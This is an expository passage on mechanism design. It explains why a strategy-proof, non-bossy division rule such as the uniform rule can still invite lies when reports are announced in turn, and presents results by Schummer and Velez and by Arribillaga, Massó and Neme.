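Suppose person 1 gets less than her ideal under the uniform rule. Then there is a shortage, and she gets the common share s. If she reports a different amount above s, nothing changes. If she reports less than s and the shortage persists, she gets no more than she reported. If her report turns the shortage into a surplus, everyone else gets at least their ideal, which is at least what they had before, so she gets at most s. No report gets her more than s, and she does not want less. The same reasoning applies in reverse when she gets more than her ideal, so the rule is strategy-proof.

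The rule is also non-bossy. By the argument above, a lie either leaves person 1's hours unchanged or moves them further from her ideal. So if a lie leaves her equally well off, her hours are unchanged, and the others have the same total to divide. If that total is less than they want, each gets the smaller of his ideal and a common share. If it is more than they want, each gets the larger of the two. In either case only one such division adds up to the total, so person 1's report affects the others only through the hours it leaves them.

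### Announcing ideals in turn

Now suppose the colleagues state their ideals aloud in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Person 1's ideal is 3 hours, and persons 3 and 4 say 0 whatever they hear. Person 2 plans to say 2 if person 1 says 3, and to say 1 otherwise.

| Person 1 says | Person 2 says | Hours they get |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25 |

Person 1 gets 2 hours by telling the truth and 2.5 by lying, so truthful reporting is not weakly dominant in the roll call.

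In the vote between A and B, only someone with a grudge or a bribe would react like this. In the auction where people bid in turn, the last bidder could give up without making himself worse off because the rule is bossy. Neither explanation seems to fit here. Under a non-bossy rule, a lie that doesn't hurt person 2 can't hurt person 1 either. But Schummer and Velez found that person 2 may follow this plan out of self-interest alone, because he can be wrong about how much the lie will hurt him.

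In their example, everyone knows that the following three cases are equally likely.

| Person 1's ideal | Person 3's ideal | Person 4's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Person 2's ideal is 1 or 2 with equal probability, whichever case holds. Each person knows only her own ideal and the reports she hears. Everyone reports honestly, with two exceptions. If person 1's ideal is 3, she says 2.5. If person 1 says 3, person 2 says 2 whatever his own ideal is.

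Take the case in which person 1's ideal is 3. Persons 3 and 4 will say 0.

| Person 2's ideal | Person 1's hours if she says 2.5 | Her hours if she says 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

She never does worse by lying and sometimes does better. When the true ideals are 3, 1, 0 and 0 hours, everyone could get what they want. Instead, they get 2.5, 1, 0.25 and 0.25 hours, so only person 2 gets their ideal amount.

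### The mistaken belief

Nobody says 3 in this equilibrium. If person 1 says it anyway, person 2 concludes that her ideal is 2, and therefore that persons 3 and 4 also want 2 hours each and will say so. The next table gives person 2's hours if his ideal is 1.

| What persons 3 and 4 will say | Person 2's hours if he says 1 | His hours if he says 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2, as he believes | 1 | 1 |
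| 0 and 0, as they will if person 1 was honest | 1 | 2 |

Person 2 is certain of the first row, so he thinks exaggerating makes no difference to anyone. If he gave the second row any probability, he would strictly prefer to say 1. His mistake would leave him with an hour of work he doesn't want and deprive person 1 of an hour she wants. Person 1 foresees this and avoids it by saying 2.5, so person 2 never has a chance to discover that he was wrong.

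These strategies and beliefs form a *sequential equilibrium*, the concept used earlier for games with a mediator. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who introduced it in 1982, define it as a strategy for each person and a belief at each information set, meaning a probability for everything the person moving there does not know. These have to satisfy two conditions:

- **Optimality.** At every information set, including those that play never reaches, each person's strategy is best for her given her belief there and the others' strategies.
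- **Consistency.** The beliefs are the limit of those that people would calculate with Bayes' rule if everyone made every possible report with some small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero.

Person 2's belief is consistent because some mistakes can be much rarer than others. Suppose person 1 says 3 with probability ε if her ideal is 2, but only with probability ε² if it is 2.5 or 3. After hearing 3, person 2 believes that person 1's ideal is 2 with probability ε/(ε + 2ε²) = 1/(1 + 2ε), which is about 98% if ε is 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks to 0.

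The belief fits the incentives in the equilibrium. If person 1's ideal is 2, persons 3 and 4 also want 2 hours each, and she gets 1 hour whether she says 2 or 3. If her ideal is 2.5 or 3, she loses hours on average by saying 3, because of person 2's reply. So person 1 loses nothing by saying 3 only if her ideal is 2. In an online appendix, Schummer and Velez show that the equilibrium passes two formal tests that game theorists use to exclude unreasonable beliefs.

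### A random order

In the first example, person 1's ideal reveals what persons 3 and 4 want. Schummer and Velez also give an example in which all four ideals are independent. There are now eight hours to cover. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each almost certainly want 2.5 hours, but each has a small chance of wanting 2.9 or 3. Person 4 almost certainly wants none, but might want 2 or 3. A lottery sets the order of speaking, and each person hears the earlier reports without learning who made them.

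Suppose person 1 speaks first and wants 3 hours, while persons 2 and 3 want 2.5 each and person 4 wants none. If person 1 says 3, whichever of persons 2 and 3 speaks next concludes that person 4 said it. In that case everyone yet to report would want at least 2.5 hours, and each person would get two hours after any report of 2 or more. Exaggerating therefore seems harmless, so he says 3 too. The exaggeration stops once person 4 says 0.

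| When person 4 speaks | Reports of persons 1, 2 and 3 | Person 1's hours |
|---|---|---|
| second | 3, 2.5, 2.5 | 3 |
| third | 3 and 3, with 2.5 from the last speaker | 2.75 |
| last | 3, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

The three positions are equally likely, so person 1 expects about 2.81 hours if she reports honestly. Reporting 2.9 arouses no suspicion and gets her 2.9 hours, which is closer to her ideal. Person 4 would get 2 hours whether she opened with 2 or 3, so the others attribute an opening report of 3 to her.

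### When every equilibrium gives the honest result

Both examples also have an honest equilibrium. Schummer and Velez prove that for every strategy-proof rule, every fixed or random order of reporting, and every common prior, some beliefs make honesty by everyone a sequential equilibrium. This is because honest people do not react to what they hear, which is also why truth was an ex post equilibrium in the open vote.

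Their main theorem excludes harmful equilibria. Suppose f is strategy-proof and non-bossy. Then every sequential equilibrium leaves everyone exactly as well off as honest reporting would, at every profile that can occur, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The order is fixed and known, and the prior has *Cartesian support*. This means that each person has a list of possible preferences, and every combination drawn from the lists has positive probability.
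- Everyone has the same list, every combination again has positive probability, and f is *weakly anonymous*, meaning that a person's own welfare does not change if the others exchange reports among themselves. The order may then be random.

If f is also non-bossy in the stronger sense that the outcome itself must not change, the equilibrium outcome is the same as under honest reporting. The uniform rule is non-bossy in this sense. A second theorem shows that, under the same conditions, honesty is a best reply for each person in every sequential equilibrium.

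The example with a fixed order violates Cartesian support, because person 1 can want 3 hours and person 3 can want 2, but never at the same time. The example with a random order satisfies it but gives person 4 a different list from the others.

### The argument for two people

With two people, no condition on the prior is needed. Person 1, whose true preference is R₁, reports Q₁. Person 2, whose true preference is R₂, hears this and replies with Q₂. Since f is strategy-proof, R₂ is a best reply. If Q₂ is also a best reply, person 2 likes f(Q₁, Q₂) and f(Q₁, R₂) equally, so the two outcomes are the same by the stronger form of non-bossiness. For example, if two people are dividing four hours, person 1 has said 3 and person 2 wants 2, then person 2 gets 2 whether he says 2 or 4, and person 1 gets the other 2 either way. Person 1 can therefore choose her report as if person 2 were always honest.

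Person 1 likes f(R₁, R₂) at least as much as f(Q₁, R₂) for each preference R₂ that person 2 might have, again because f is strategy-proof. If reporting Q₁ is optimal for her, it must do as well on average as reporting R₁. It can never do better, so it must do equally well for every R₂ to which she gives positive probability. By non-bossiness, f(Q₁, R₂) and f(R₁, R₂) are then the same outcome for each such R₂. Every equilibrium therefore produces the same outcome as truthful reporting.

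This argument requires person 1 to give positive probability to person 2's actual preference. She does, because she speaks first and knows only the prior and her own preference.

With three people, persons 1 and 2 can still treat person 3 as honest, since he speaks last. But person 2 speaks after hearing person 1's report. If person 1 never makes that report in equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine what person 2 should conclude from it. He may assign probability zero to person 3's actual preference, and then tell a lie that is harmless under every preference he considers possible but harmful under the actual one. Person 1 may have to lie to avoid prompting this. In the overtime example, persons 3 and 4 together act as the last speaker.

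Cartesian support prevents this mistake, because nothing person 2 concludes about person 1's preference can rule out any preference on person 3's list. A lie by person 2 must therefore be harmless whichever of those preferences person 3 has.

The conditions hold for almost every prior in a precise mathematical sense, since arbitrarily small probabilities are enough. This is also a weakness of the result. Suppose that after hearing 3, person 2 thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that persons 3 and 4 want nothing. If he says 2 instead of 1, he loses a thousandth of an hour on average. The theorem assumes that he cares about this loss. If he does not, an honest person 1 can still lose a full hour.

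### What changes when everyone knows everyone

People can reach the false conclusion only if they are unsure of one another's preferences. If person 2 knew that the ideals were 3, 1, 0 and 0, he would know that saying 2 would get him a second hour he doesn't want.

When weakly dominated strategies are repeatedly deleted from a game, the result can depend on the order of deletion. *Order independence for iterated weak dominance* (Marx and Swinkels, 1997) shows that the order does not matter in games that satisfy *transference of decision-maker indifference*, which means that whenever a change of strategy leaves the person who makes it equally well off, it leaves everyone else equally well off too. *Hybrid Procedures* (Koriyama and Núñez, 2013) explains that if everyone observes every move in such games, every order of deletion leaves only the payoffs of backward induction, which means solving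 the game from the last move to the first.

Schummer and Velez point out that if a strategy-proof rule meets the condition, a roll call among people who know one another's preferences gives everyone the payoffs from honest reporting whenever they play optimally at every point in the tree. Their own theorem gives the same conclusion with non-bossiness alone, because a prior that allows only one profile trivially has Cartesian support.

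Non-bossiness compares a lie only with the truth, whereas Marx and Swinkels's condition also compares two lies, and this difference matters for the uniform rule. Suppose person 1's ideal is 1 hour and the others report 2, 1 and 0 hours. If she says 0, she gets 0.5 hours, and if she says 3, she gets 1.5. She may be indifferent between the two, but the person who reported 2 gets 2 hours in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

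When everyone knows everyone's preferences, a roll call can even remove bad equilibria that sealed reports allow. Suppose the ideals are again 3, 1, 0 and 0, but all four colleagues write down 1. Each gets one hour, and nobody can change this alone, so these reports are a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The common share stays at 1 if person 1 writes 3 instead, and also if person 3 writes 0, which creates a surplus. In the roll call, person 1 can say 3 and get her 3 hours, however the others optimally respond.

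### Schools and kindergartens

Some organisers already publish reports while they are still collecting them. Schummer and Velez mention the Wake County school district in North Carolina, where parents can see aggregated information about earlier applications. In several Estonian municipalities, a public website lists individual families' preferences for scarce kindergarten places. Families benefit because they can concentrate on the schools they still have a chance of getting.

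Whether publishing the reports also gives participants reasons to misreport depends on the assignment rule and on what they know about one another. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof and non-bossy, so the theorems cover it. Deferred acceptance can be bossy, so the theorems do not cover it in general. Even with a suitable rule, Cartesian support fails if someone is certain that two siblings or partners want the same thing, or that two competitors want opposite things, because one person's wishes then rule out some wishes of the other. The model also assumes that chance or the organiser sets the order of reports, so the theorems do not cover families that can wait to see what others do.

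### A game with an obviously dominant strategy

The overtime organiser can avoid all these problems by asking smaller questions. The uniform rule is one of the *sequential allotment rules*, which Salvador Barberà, Matthew Jackson and Alejandro Neme characterised in 1997 as exactly the division rules that are strategy-proof, efficient and *replacement monotonic*. Replacement monotonicity means that if a changed report gives the reporter more, nobody else gets more, and if it gives her less, nobody else gets less. It implies non-bossiness. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023), in *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof*, show that each of these rules has an extensive game in which honesty is obviously dominant, provided that the good comes in whole units.

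With four people and four hours, the uniform rule guarantees everyone one hour. The organiser asks each person whether she wants exactly that, less, or more. Anyone who wants exactly one hour gets it and leaves. The organiser then moves one hour at a time from a person who wants less to a person who wants more, and asks both whether they want to go further. The game ends when no one left wants less or no one left wants more. If the ideals are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the game goes as follows.

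| Person | Options | Answer | Guaranteed hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 / 1 / more than 1 | more than 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | less than 1 / 1 / more than 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | less than 1 / 1 / more than 1 | less than 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | less than 1 / 1 / more than 1 | less than 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2 / more than 2 | more than 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 3 / more than 3 | 3 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |

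Persons 3 and 4 have nothing left to decide once they reach 0. The uniform rule treats them alike, so the organiser needs a fixed order to determine who gives up an hour first, which here is person 4.

Honesty is obviously dominant for person 1 at her first question. If she honestly asks for more, she keeps at least one hour, and her hours can only rise towards 3, where she can stop. If she takes one hour or asks for less, she ends up with at most one hour. Her worst result from honesty is therefore as good as her best result from lying, whatever the others do or hear. The same comparison works at each later question, with 2 hours and then 3 in place of 1. Arribillaga and colleagues add that honesty stays obviously dominant if people see only their own options, so the organiser could run the procedure through a website.

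Person 2 can still take an hour that person 1 wants by falsely asking for more, and she cannot prevent this by lying. But he no longer holds the belief that led him to do so in the roll call. Person 1's possible ideals were 2, 2.5 and 3, and she gives the same first answer, "more than 1", for all three. Person 2 learns nothing from it and still considers them equally likely, so if his ideal is 1, he strictly prefers to take his hour and leave. The organiser can accommodate the ideal of 2.5 by dividing the time into half-hours, but this requires more questions. Arribillaga and colleagues do not extend the game to amounts that vary continuously, because such games raise separate technical difficulties.

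Other rules in the family treat people differently, for example by seniority. They may guarantee one set of amounts in a shortage and another in a surplus, which complicates the opening questions. In an example from the same paper, four people divide seven units, with guarantees of 0, 1, 1 and 5 in a shortage and 4, 0, 2 and 1 in a surplus. Person 4 can therefore secure any amount from 1 to 5, and person 2 can secure 0 or 1, before anyone knows whether there will be a shortage. The organiser questions these two people first and uses their answers to narrow the gap between the two sets. If the four people's ideal amounts are 1, 1, 3 and 0, person 2 takes 1 and person 4 asks for less than 1. Both sets of guarantees then equal 3, 1, 2 and 1. Person 1 asks for less and person 3 for more, so one unit moves from person 1 to person 3, and the final amounts are 2, 1, 3 and 1.

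Without replacement monotonicity, such a game may not exist. Suppose three people divide two units, and persons 2 and 3 take what they want in turn while person 1 gets the rest. Person 1's report decides only which of the other two chooses first. The rule is strategy-proof and efficient, but person 1 can shift units between the others without changing her own share. If the organiser asks her first and she wants 1 unit, an honest answer might leave her with 2 because the others want none, while a lie might leave her with 1 because the others want 1 between them. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant for her, and Arribillaga and colleagues show that asking person 2 or 3 first does not help.

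Even where such a game exists, people can make mistakes in it. A person who wants 3 hours of overtime has to answer correctly three times, and one early mistake ends her chance of getting them. Such mistakes accumulated in Brown, Stephenson and Velez's experiment on dividing a good.
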